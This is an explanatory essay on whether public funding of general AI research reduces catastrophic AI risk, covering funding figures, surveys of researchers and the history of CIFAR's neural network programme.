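# Government funding of general AI research as a safety measure: the case for and against

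## General AI research, safety research and who pays for them

Governments have funded artificial intelligence research since the 1960s, mostly for the sake of science, economic growth, medicine and defence. As AI systems have become more capable, many researchers have come to worry about severe harm from them, such as attacks that AI makes easier to carry out, or systems that people can no longer control. Some people now argue that public money for AI research of all kinds reduces this danger, because it gives knowledge and computing power to people outside a few companies. Others think this funding mostly brings the danger closer.

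### Two kinds of research

General AI research aims to make AI more capable or more widely useful, or to advance the field, and does not have to serve safety. The term is easily confused with research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. For example, a project to improve translation software for hospitals is general AI research but not AGI research. Safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, to detect when they do not, or to limit the resulting harm.

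The US government's budget papers contain examples of both general AI research and safety research. NITRD (2026), the programme through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research, lists planning (breaking a goal into steps and working through them) among the basic abilities that public money should advance. In an earlier count, NITRD gave general methods for machine vision as an example of core AI research. Both are clear cases of general AI research. The 2026 list also includes two clear cases of safety research under a separate heading, on security. These are interpretability (working out from the inside why a model produces its output) and controllability (making sure that people can correct or stop a system).

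Robustness is harder to classify. A robust system keeps working when its inputs are unfamiliar or someone has tampered with them, and the 2026 list puts robustness next to planning and reasoning. A driverless car that recognises a stop sign under snow is safer, but it is also a better product that its maker can sell in more places. The same work therefore speeds up capability progress, the growth in what AI systems can do. Any such speed-up is called capability spillover, whatever the purpose of the research, and safety projects often cause some.

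Funders do not always try to separate general AI research from safety research. In *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), the European Commission announced a virtual research institute, RAISE, with €108 million for its pilot phase. RAISE is supposed to advance core AI capabilities and make AI safe and trustworthy, all from the same budget. In the United States, NITRD breaks federal spending down by agency and subject but counts AI as a single subject, so readers cannot tell how much of the money goes to interpretability and how much to planning.

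### How the money reaches researchers

Grants are the largest channel for government funding of AI research in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field, lists 22,364 federal AI grants between 2013 and 2024, with a median size of $304,000. Most of the money came from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Health and Human Services. Grant holders usually publish their findings, so anyone, including companies, can build on them.

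Governments also supply compute, the computing power needed to train, run and study AI systems, by buying supercomputers and sharing out time on them. By Stanford HAI's count, the number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025. Governments do not always increase compute and grants together. Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, reported a budget proposal that would provide $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and cut non-defence research by 10%.

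Prizes pay only for results. In 2005 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave $2 million to the Stanford team whose driverless car finished a desert course fastest. National laboratories do research on the state's own sites and can keep it secret. Through procurement, agencies buy AI systems or services for their own use, which helps companies more than it advances science. In China, state investment funds also buy stakes in AI companies. The most ambitious form of funding would be a state project to build AGI, like the wartime project that built the atomic bomb.

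These differences matter for safety because they determine who gets the results. Any developer, careful or not, can use a published method, but only people the government approves can use a public supercomputer, and the government could attach conditions to their access.

### The claim and its routes

The claim under discussion is that spending on general AI research lowers the risk of severe harm from AI. Someone can reject it and still want the spending, for the sake of new medicines, say. Its supporters have four routes in mind:

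- Public money keeps experts in universities and public bodies who understand advanced AI and do not owe their salaries to a company that sells it.
- It gives governments the staff and machines to test powerful models themselves, before and after release.
- Researchers with their own compute and models depend less on companies for access, and can publish findings that a company would dislike.
- It could strengthen a cautious developer, so that whoever first reaches dangerous capabilities is also willing to spend time and money on precautions.

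Opponents point to three routes by which the same money could do harm:

- AI progress speeds up, which leaves less time to solve the safety problems.
- Open methods and subsidies bring more rivals close to the front, and each of them has a reason to hurry.
- Grants train people, and many of those people go on to capability work, often at the companies that already lead.

All seven could operate at once, and a single grant could set off several of them.

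### Relative speed, and what would have happened anyway

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) proposed that governments consider the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that raise a risk and speeding up those that lower it. They saw research funding as one tool for doing this and AI as one field where the approach looks promising. Their forum post about the paper, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The approach requires someone who can foresee what each technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible.

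Differential progress means advancing protective technology faster than dangerous technology. A grant that speeds up safety research can therefore still do harm if it speeds up capabilities more. Suppose that without the grant, AI would reach some dangerous ability in month 60 and a reliable way to control such AI would be ready in month 66, leaving the world exposed for six months. If the grant speeds up capabilities by three months and safety research by two, the ability arrives in month 57 and the safeguard in month 64, so the exposure grows to seven months. In general, if a grant speeds up capabilities by *c* months and safety research by *s* months, the exposure changes by *c* − *s*, so the grant helps only when *s* is larger than *c*.

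So far the example assumes that nobody would have done any of the work without the grant. Often somebody would have. The counterfactual effect of the funding is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, and it can change the answer completely:

| What happens without the grant | Capabilities sped up by | Safety sped up by | Change in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
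| Nobody does the work | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month longer |
| Companies hire the same people, who produce 2.5 months of capability progress and no safety progress | 0.5 months | 2 months | 1.5 months shorter |
| A charity pays for the safety part, and nobody for the rest | 3 months | 0 months | 3 months longer |

The researchers write the same papers in all three rows. Whether the grant was a good idea depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. That is a large part of why this argument is so hard to settle.

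Public spending can draw in more private spending (crowding in) or replace it (crowding out). China offers some evidence of crowding in. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* describes 4,115 AI firms that took money from both state and private venture funds. The state invested first in 71% of them. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), whose study *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* is the source of that figure, interpret this as private investors following a signal from the state. That is plausible, especially as the pattern was stronger for firms with a weaker record of their own. But the order of investment does not prove that state money attracted private money, and some of those private investors would presumably have invested anyway.

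Counting months also leaves out some effects. If the safeguard were going to be ready well before the danger, losing a month of the margin might do no harm. But the grant in the example brings the dangerous ability forward from month 60 to month 57, so legislators and regulators lose three months as well. However, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that while one more year before very advanced AI might well lower the total risk to humanity, a delay of centuries would not, because each further year of safety research would achieve less and other dangerous technologies would keep adding risk in the meantime.

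Faster science may also favour protection by default. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), about twenty years have typically passed between a scientific discovery and the technology that uses it, and new technologies start out expensive and get cheaper. Large, well-funded and well-coordinated groups can therefore use a discovery first, and could use it for defence. At its peak, the atomic bomb project employed about a thousandth of the American workforce, and no terrorist group has ever built an atomic bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more pessimistic about protective technology, arguing that it would have to work in every important domain and against every kind of weapon of mass destruction.

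The twenty-year lag seems a poor guide to AI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT reached the public five years later. The well-funded groups that move first in AI are also largely the companies whose systems worry people.

### How much money

US agencies put about $20.4 billion into AI between 2013 and 2024, by Stanford HAI's count: $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and about $650 million in more flexible agreements. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 alone.

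That comparison sets twelve years of public money against one exceptional year of private money. When the years match, the ratio is smaller but still large. The private figures in Stanford HAI's economy chapter imply roughly $471 billion for 2013–2024, or 23 times the public total, and about $110 billion for 2024 alone, against $5.9 billion of public money.

Neither figure in the comparison measures research spending. The private figure covers venture capital and similar deals, and much of that money pays for chips, electricity and sales staff. It omits the larger sum that big technology companies spend out of their own revenue. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, puts the capital spending of the big American cloud companies at $760 billion for 2026. The public figure includes a good deal of spending on the use of AI. The largest buyers in 2024 after the Pentagon were the Treasury and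 the Department of Veterans Affairs, neither of which is known for developing new kinds of AI. Because the public figure counts awards, it probably also omits some of the work government laboratories do with their own staff.

NITRD's tables are the better guide to spending on AI research and development. They add up to about $3.9 billion for 2024, an estimated $4.2 billion for 2025 and a proposed $2.8 billion for 2026, including defence research. The actual cut may be smaller, since Congress sets the final amounts and agencies tend to get more than the request. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), puts all federal research in the same request at $181.4 billion, so AI makes up less than 2% of it. In 2024 a group of senators proposed $32 billion a year, about eight times what agencies spent on AI research that year.

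Both sides can cite these ratios. If public money is such a small part of the total, it can hardly do much to speed up the leading companies or to make research independent of them. But ideas cost less than data centres, and a modest grant can produce a method that companies later spend billions on, so a funder's share of spending is a weak guide to its influence.

Stanford HAI's count of European government spending on AI leaves out more than it includes. It records about $3.7 billion in AI contracts over 2013–2024, of which Britain accounts for $1.6 billion. Some of these figures are maximum values that governments may never have spent in full, and the count excludes grants. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has alone put more than €8 billion into AI since 2021, including €1.6 billion in 2025, according to the European Commission. National research grants would add to that.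 The European Commission (2025) also plans to double the programme's yearly AI spending to more than €3 billion. Private investment in European AI companies was only $20.9 billion in 2025, so the programme's AI spending that year was roughly a twelfth as large. In the United States, all federal spending on AI research was about one seventieth of private AI investment. A European government that wants to change the direction of its AI sector has more leverage per euro, but over a much smaller sector.

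There is no good current figure for China's public spending on AI research. The best estimate is still from Acharya and Arnold's *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), which put it at a few billion dollars in 2018. They had low to moderate confidence in that number, and more confidence that it was not tens of billions. The estimate is eight years out of date, and spending has probably grown since. Analysts at the IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute, an American research centre, found only $138 million of Chinese non-defence spending in 2018 that they could fairly compare with the US figures.

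Some much larger published figures measure state investment in companies. Chinese state investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI. Stanford SCCEI summarizes the same research but gives AI-related firms 23% of a $912 billion total, which would be about $210 billion. The funds bought shares in the hope of a return, and the IDA analysts rejected this money as a match for US federal spending. It also excludes most of the state's support for chips. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* lists three rounds of the national chip fund that total about $98 billion.

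Tech Wire Asia (2025) reported a Bank of America forecast of up to $98 billion in Chinese AI capital spending for 2025, including $56 billion from government. On this broad measure, which includes construction, the Chinese state probably does outspend American federal and state governments, as the security firm Recorded Future says. Private investment is much lower in China than in the United States. It was $12.4 billion in 2025, less than a twentieth of the American total.

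## What surveys of researchers and policy specialists show

None of the main surveys has published a result that shows whether many researchers oppose public spending on general AI research as a safety measure, although this is a common claim in the debate. To test it, a survey would have to ask about public money, about general research as opposed to safety research, and about the effect on risk. Researchers have repeatedly said in surveys that they want more safety research, with majorities of around 70% in recent years, but they could want that without opposing public funding of general research.

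### The Rethink Priorities survey

The survey closest in design is *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises large funders. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, commissioned the project. In October and November 2022, the organisers wrote to 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. Longtermism is the view that the far future matters a great deal morally, so longtermist AI governance is mostly policy work to prevent disasters from which humanity could never recover.

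The organisers listed 53 "intermediate goals" and asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but broader than a single project. The organisers gave developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines as an example from global health. Respondents could suggest further goals. They also described their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of very powerful AI with a good outcome. They then estimated when such AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. The organisers thought the field did not know well enough which goals to pursue, and hoped the answers would help.

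Rethink Priorities published the survey's design on public web pages but left out the ratings. Those pages give no figure for the 107 specialists' views on general AI research, and they do not show whether it was among the 53 goals. The ratings are in an online folder, which readers at first had to ask to see. In a comment under the forum version, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, an organiser explained that anyone with the link could now open the folder, partly because their sense of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because they had reached a limit on the number of individual readers. The folder still has its own rules on sharing.

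Even a published low rating would be hard to interpret. The question was about where funding should go, and the organisers wanted to help funders, many of which are charities. A charity cannot pay for a national science budget but can pay people to campaign for one. A specialist with no objection to government AI budgets might still give a low rating, because they think such a campaign would waste a charity's money when governments are raising those budgets anyway.

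The answers are also old. Nearly all of the survey period had passed when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and most politicians had shown little interest in AI until then. A specialist who thought in 2022 that governments would never learn to test AI models might well have changed their mind since.

### Low priority and harmful

Someone who rates general AI research poorly may oppose funding it because they think the spending would make the world less safe than no spending at all, or may only think that other uses of the money would do more good.

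Ranking a general programme below a safety programme doesn't show whether the general programme would make the world safer. Suppose a safety programme would speed up safety research by four months and capabilities by one. This would shorten exposure, the time between a dangerous ability and a reliable safeguard, by three months. A general programme at the same price would speed up safety research by two months and capabilities by one and a half, shortening exposure by half a month. A well-informed respondent would rank the general programme below the safety programme, although it would still make the world slightly safer. If the general programme instead sped up capabilities by three months, it would lengthen exposure by a month, and the respondent would give the same ranking.

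Whether this matters to a government depends on where the money would otherwise go. If a minister is dividing a fixed AI budget, "low priority" is a good reason to move money from general research to safety research. If the money would otherwise go to a new motorway, the minister needs to know whether the general research does harm, which can't be learned from a ranking of AI projects.

Respondents may pick the middle of the scale because they think a grant could do either a lot of good or a lot of damage, or because they are confident it would do nothing. The first group is probably common, since people in the field complain that they don't know which goals to pursue. A better survey would first ask whether the spending would raise or lower the risk compared with no spending, then how sure respondents are, and then what they would rather fund.

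### Majorities for safety research

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has run several surveys of machine-learning researchers, who study systems that learn from data. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, in which 47% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, including 12% who wanted much more. Another 41% were content with the existing level, and 11% wanted less.

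Three years later, another team asked 524 researchers a shorter question: "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?" *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% wanted it to have more priority, though different definitions may account for some of the rise since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% of the 1,329 people who answered AI Impacts' version in autumn 2023 also wanted more priority, almost the same share as in the previous year's survey.

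These are large majorities. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues carefully defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, as opposed to improving their capabilities. This was a sensible way to separate the two kinds of research, but it leaves out whatever more capable systems already contribute to safety. The question therefore did not cover the disputed claim that ordinary AI research also makes AI somewhat safer.

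The question did not mention governments or money either. A respondent who wants more priority for safety might be thinking of grants, what companies tell their staff to work on, or which papers conferences accept. Respondents were also comparing against the priority that safety research has now, so they could want more of it and more of everything else too.

Another part of the same survey suggests that many researchers do think this way. Grace and colleagues presented respondents with an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system may deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Of the respondents, 54% thought this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers would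 be strange if most researchers saw general AI research as a danger.

Policy specialists have also strongly supported safety, though in answer to questions about companies. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, lists all 50 statements that the experts rated. All of the statements are about what companies trying to build AGI should do, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, and none is about government research budgets. Nobody disagreed that a significant fraction of these companies' staff should work on safety rather than capabilities. The experts also tended to agree that independent researchers should have access to released models, which would serve one of the aims of public funding at little public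 cost.

More recent work has mostly compared kinds of safety research with each other. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranks lines of research in AI reliability and security for funders. Its respondents tended to prefer concrete work in particular areas to abstract theory, and rated research on the safety of groups of interacting AI systems highly. The sample was too small to conclude much about some areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a synthesis that researchers, companies and officials revised over several rounds of comments, so it records broad agreement and gives no percentages. Both would be useful to a funder who has already decided to pay for safety research, but neither compares safety research with general AI research.

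### Faster or slower

Opponents of general research funding worry most about the speed of AI progress, and researchers disagree about which speed is best. Grace and colleagues asked which pace over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38% chose a faster pace than the current one, 27% the current pace, and 35% a slower one, including 5% who chose a much slower one.

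If 70% want more priority for safety research and 38% want faster progress, at least 8% must want both, assuming that the people who answered each question were typical of the whole sample. The overlap would be about 27% if the two opinions were unrelated. The researchers who want both support more safety work but do not want AI as a whole to slow down.

However, the wording limits what anyone can conclude about public funding. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, but a grant or a share of a public supercomputer helps some groups more than others. Supporters of the spending are counting on this uneven effect.

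Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half the funding. They asked the same about four other inputs. On average, respondents thought that all five had mattered substantially, which supports the opponents' premise that money speeds up AI. But they thought that the fall in the cost of computing had mattered most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms, which are mostly what university grants pay for, would have slowed the field least. These answers are weak evidence, because a surprising number of people said that halving an input would have changed nothing or wiped out all progress, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question.

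In a larger survey from University College London (UCL), four in ten respondents rejected the idea that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). This is compatible with the 2023 result, because "as quickly as possible" is an extreme position that a researcher who would like somewhat faster progress can easily reject.

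### A question about government funding

Of these surveys, only UCL's has a published question directly about government funding for AI: "How should government funding for AI be changed in these areas?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses survey responses from 4,260 researchers, collected in June and July 2024. Respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI.

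Research on AI for hospitals and schools is general AI research, so this result is some evidence that researchers favor public spending on it. The result does not show whether they think this spending improves safety. A respondent who wants more money for medical AI presumably wants better medicine, and might think the effect on catastrophic risk is small or might never have considered it. The survey listed areas of AI by use, so respondents could not choose between general research and safety research.

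Other answers bear indirectly on the supporters' case. A majority of respondents thought that the technology industry has too much influence over priorities for AI research. When asked to describe their greatest worry in their own words, about 4% named the concentration of power in a few hands. Far fewer said that leading research no longer happens in universities, or that only rich organisations can afford the necessary computing. Researchers with these worries might well support grants and public supercomputers, but O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask what respondents would do about the industry's influence.

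The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, collected 475 survey responses for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly. Respondents with this priority could still support most general AI research, which is not an attempt to build AGI and could easily have an acceptable balance of risk and benefit.

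For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) consulted 29 European specialists over two rounds of questions in 2024. They asked, among other things, whether Europe needs an industrial policy for AI, meaning public support for an AI industry. This is related to government funding of AI research, but someone can favour either support for companies or research grants without having a view on the other. The specialists' most common worry about AI's effect on democracy was again the concentration of power, which 55% named.

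### Who answered

"Researchers" in the common statement covers very different groups. The table shows which groups each survey reached and how closely its questions addressed general research funding.

| Survey | Who answered | Share of those invited | Nearest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | 524 machine-learning researchers, 2019 | 17% | Priority of AI safety |
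| Rethink Priorities | 107 specialists in longtermist AI governance, 2022 | 47% | Funding for 53 goals; ratings not on the public pages |
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 experts on AGI safety and governance, 2023 | 55% | Neither kind of research: company practices |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | 15% | Priority of safety research |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers, 2024 | 4% | Government funding for AI by area of use |
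| Ojanen and colleagues | 29 European policy specialists, 2024 | 14% | Neither kind of research: regulation and industrial policy |

The low response rates could bias the results, since people with strong opinions may be more likely to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that figure matches the share of people who started the survey. The answers they analysed came from about 4% of those they emailed.

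Who receives the invitation probably matters more. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Many people in such jobs depend on public grants, so they know first-hand what grants achieve but also stand to gain from more of them. Rethink Priorities chose people for their knowledge of a field that exists because its members fear an AI catastrophe. They have probably thought harder about the dangers of rapid AI development than the average computer scientist, and they are more likely to work for organisations that compete for safety funding. No published survey includes both groups' answers to the same question about research funding.

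Researchers and policy specialists do seem to disagree on one related question. Most respondents to the UCL survey wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which roughly means that anyone can download and modify them. The GovAI experts leaned towards thinking that companies should not release powerful models this way unless they can show that it is safe. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and O'Donovan and colleagues did not define "open source". Still, it suggests that the specialists would worry more than the researchers about spreading AI methods through public research.

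An informal poll of 50 blog readers with experience in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, illustrates how a group's own work can influence its answers. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how they valued various goods, measured in extra alignment researchers. The typical respondent valued one such researcher at about $125,000 of grant money. By one commenter's reading, respondents valued a five-point improvement in American AI policy about the same as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker. The commenter, who admitted a bias towards policy work, thought they were greatly overrating their own community compared with the US government. Another reader replied that good think tanks were asking for only a few million dollars each, so the valuation might be about right. The poll covered private giving, not public research budgets, but people who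 value alignment researchers this highly would probably rank general AI research low, whether or not they thought it harmful.

Even within one group, survey results can depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the UCL survey, only about 3% named such a risk as their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology, and they criticise the earlier survey for treating respondents as forecasters. But someone can believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. A campaigner for or against research funding could quote either figure accurately and still mislead people.

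The UCL survey also suggests that belief in powerful AI does not lead researchers to a single view on how fast to develop it. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Only a small minority named those worries, so they may not be the same people who wanted rapid development.

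All of these answers date from 2024 or earlier, apart from those in *Expert Survey*. Tech Brew pointed out that the UCL survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Opinions about speed could have changed a good deal since then.

### The July 2026 letter and other public positions

The clearest recent sign of such a change is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of frontier AI developers published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signatories at 1,224 the day after publication, and Willison (2026) put it at 1,324 by 2 August. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and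 Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

The signatories argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories do not ask for a slowdown now.

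The letter is good evidence that many people who build the most capable systems take the danger of speed seriously, but weak evidence about research funding. It concerns AI systems that do AI research, and the leading companies pay for that work themselves. Its only request for government support is for something closer to safety research than to general AI research. People who disagreed with the letter also had no way to record that on it, so the signatures can't be converted into a percentage of staff.

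Other named experts' positions are also hard to classify as for or against. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark sat on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which shows that they support safety research but not what they think of the rest of the science budget. O'Donovan and colleagues worry that AI research is moving into private companies, where secrecy could make researchers' views harder to hear. Their concern is close to the supporters' argument for independent experts, although they propose more public dialogue. Sandbrink and colleagues favor a differential approach, so they would presumably back some general AI projects and hold back others.

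Most outright opposition from named people is to particular plans, such as the senators' $32 billion proposal and the idea of a state project to build AGI. Critics of one plan don't necessarily object to the other, and someone who objects to both could still sign the July letter and apply for a university grant.

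## Canada's neural network programme and the long reach of small grants

Following one public grant over many years gives some idea of how much capability progress it caused, which surveys can't show. In the best-known example, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit funded by government money and private donations, began supporting a small group of scientists working on neural networks in 2004. Eight years later, the group's leader and two of his students produced the result that turned the technology industry towards deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems.

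### The programme and its budget

A neural network is a program that learns from examples. Its many simple units each add up the numbers they receive, giving some more weight than others, and pass on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers improve. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton's *Deep Learning for AI* contrasts this with an older approach in which people design the symbols and the rules of reasoning by hand. Neural networks had fallen out of favour twice by 2004. They lost to hand-written rules in the 1960s and to other learning methods in the 1990s, when datasets were small, according to Hinton's slides for *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*.

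Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born computer scientist, had moved to Toronto in 1987 with a CIFAR fellowship. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, describes how Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed the new programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. They wanted to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to use the answers to build computers that learn in similar ways. The programme was general AI research with no safety purpose.

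Early members included Yann LeCun, who later ran AI research at Facebook, and Andrew Ng, who later helped start Google's deep learning team. Hinton directed the programme until 2013. Members stayed at their own universities and met a few times a year. In 2005 they started a summer school in Toronto with 28 participants, and it now has more than 2,700 alumni.

The programme received about C$10 million over ten years, roughly as much as thirty typical American federal AI grants. That figure is plausible given later accounts from Canada's innovation department, ISED (2022), which list spending of about C$5.5 million on the successor programme between 2016 and 2021, with no more than C$1.25 million in any year.

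But C$10 million is much less than the research cost the public. CIFAR mainly pays for researchers to meet and work together, while Canada's research councils pay for most of the salaries and equipment. The councils' combined budget is about a hundred times CIFAR's, and 51 of the 58 researchers at Canadian institutions who answered ISED's survey of CIFAR's main programmes also had council funding. In Robinson's interview *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton credits one of these councils alongside CIFAR, and in his slides he dates the government-funded research behind the breakthroughs from 1987. The C$10 million paid for a network of meetings and fellowships, added to work that other public bodies were already funding, so citing it as the price of the deep learning revolution leaves out most of the public spending.

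### From 2006 to the ImageNet contest

Networks with many layers can represent complicated patterns, but in 2004 they were very hard to train. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a method that trained one layer at a time. Each layer learned to model the patterns in the layer below from unlabelled examples, and the researchers then adjusted the whole network together. Bengio's group in Montreal soon got similar results with other types of network. By 2009 researchers in Toronto had used deep networks to greatly improve speech recognition, and several big companies adopted the approach.

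In 2009 Alex Krizhevsky, one of Hinton's students, described CIFAR-10, a dataset named after the institute. Its 60,000 tiny pictures, sorted into ten categories, let researchers test ideas quickly. *Impact of the CIFAR Datasets on the development of deep learning* credits it with a crucial role in the field's early development and finds that it was also important in teaching.

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Hinton and another student, Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet contest, in which programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. Their network missed the right answer in 15.3% of cases, against 26.2% for the next-best team. They had trained it on 1.2 million photographs in less than a week, with two graphics cards made for video games. Google bought their start-up the following year for a reported $44 million, several times what CIFAR had spent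 on the programme in a decade.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The winning network combined ingredients from several places, and the programme had a hand in only some of them.

| Ingredient | Origin | Link to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Back-propagation, the rule for adjusting the weights | Several researchers, including Hinton, by the 1980s | Older than the programme |
| A network design suited to images | Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and LeCun at Bell Labs, 1980s | Older than the programme |
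| Fast graphics processors | Nvidia, for video games | None |
| ImageNet's labelled photographs | Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton and Stanford | None |
| Units that are easier to train, and a way to stop the network memorising its examples | Mostly programme members and their students, 2009–2012 | Strong |
| Small images for quick experiments | Krizhevsky and others in Toronto, 2009 | Strong |

Hinton's own explanation fits the table. He says deep networks worked from 2009 onwards, given a lot of data, a lot of computing power and a few technical tricks. Of these, the programme supplied tricks. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote in their 2012 paper that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available" (GPUs are graphics processors). The winning system did not use the layer-by-layer method of 2006, the programme's most celebrated early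 invention, because more data and better units had made it unnecessary.

Dan Cireşan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues in Switzerland were rivals outside the programme. In 2011 they trained similar networks on graphics cards, and the networks beat human volunteers at recognising traffic signs. The ImageNet contest took place every year, so if the Toronto team had not entered in 2012, someone else would probably have won with a neural network within a year or two.

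The programme still mattered. Three people can win a contest, but the industry then needed hundreds who knew how to build such systems, and a large share of the experts it could hire had trained with programme members. Without the meetings and the summer school, some of them would presumably have worked on something more fashionable. The Swiss group also worked at a publicly funded institute, so its work doesn't show what would have happened without public money. Deep learning might have arrived a year or two later without CIFAR's C$10 million, and much later without any public grants for neural networks since the 1980s, though cheap processors would eventually have led somebody to try it.

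The researchers' own accounts are of limited help. ISED asked members of all CIFAR's main research programmes what would have happened to their work without the institute. About 24% said the research would not have happened, and 63% said it might have, but would have suffered in scope, quality or timing. The respondents had all benefited from the money, and the survey covered 2016–2021, when neural network research was no longer short of support. According to an earlier evaluation, ISED (2017), better evidence is hard to get because other funders share the cost of most CIFAR projects, and CIFAR's researchers often produce their results in their main jobs, which others pay for.

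Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019) quotes Hinton as saying that he would never have moved to Canada without CIFAR. In Do (2025), published in *Reach 2025*, he says more cautiously that he came partly because of its fellowship. These statements are better evidence of what Canada gained than of what the world gained. Hinton had already worked on neural networks through years of discouragement, so he would probably have continued if he had stayed in the United States. A government that wants an AI industry can count his move as a success, but the move matters little to someone worried about the worldwide speed of AI progress unless Hinton got more done in Toronto than he would have in Pittsburgh.

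A year gained in 2012 also does not mean that dangerous AI arrives a year earlier. Later systems needed far more computing power, so some of the head start would have been lost waiting for chips, but demand from deep learning also gave Nvidia a reason to design chips for it sooner. A later start might also have made progress more sudden, because researchers would already have had much faster machines when they discovered the method. That would have left less time to study weak systems before strong ones appeared. I would not put much weight on any single estimate, in months, of the whole effect.

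### Choosing the winner afterwards

CIFAR's support for neural networks is famous because the research succeeded. In the 1980s Japan's government spent about $400 million on the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to produce intelligent computers based on logic, but the project had little lasting effect on AI. CIFAR itself was running 14 research programmes in 2017, on subjects from microbes to social inequality, and nobody claims that they all transformed industries.

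This matters for estimating what the next grant will do. Suppose one small programme in fifty brings an important AI method forward by a year and the other forty-nine have no such effect. If each programme costs C$10 million, gaining that year costs C$500 million, and the average gain per programme is about a week. That is still a large effect for C$10 million, but far smaller than that of the one successful programme.

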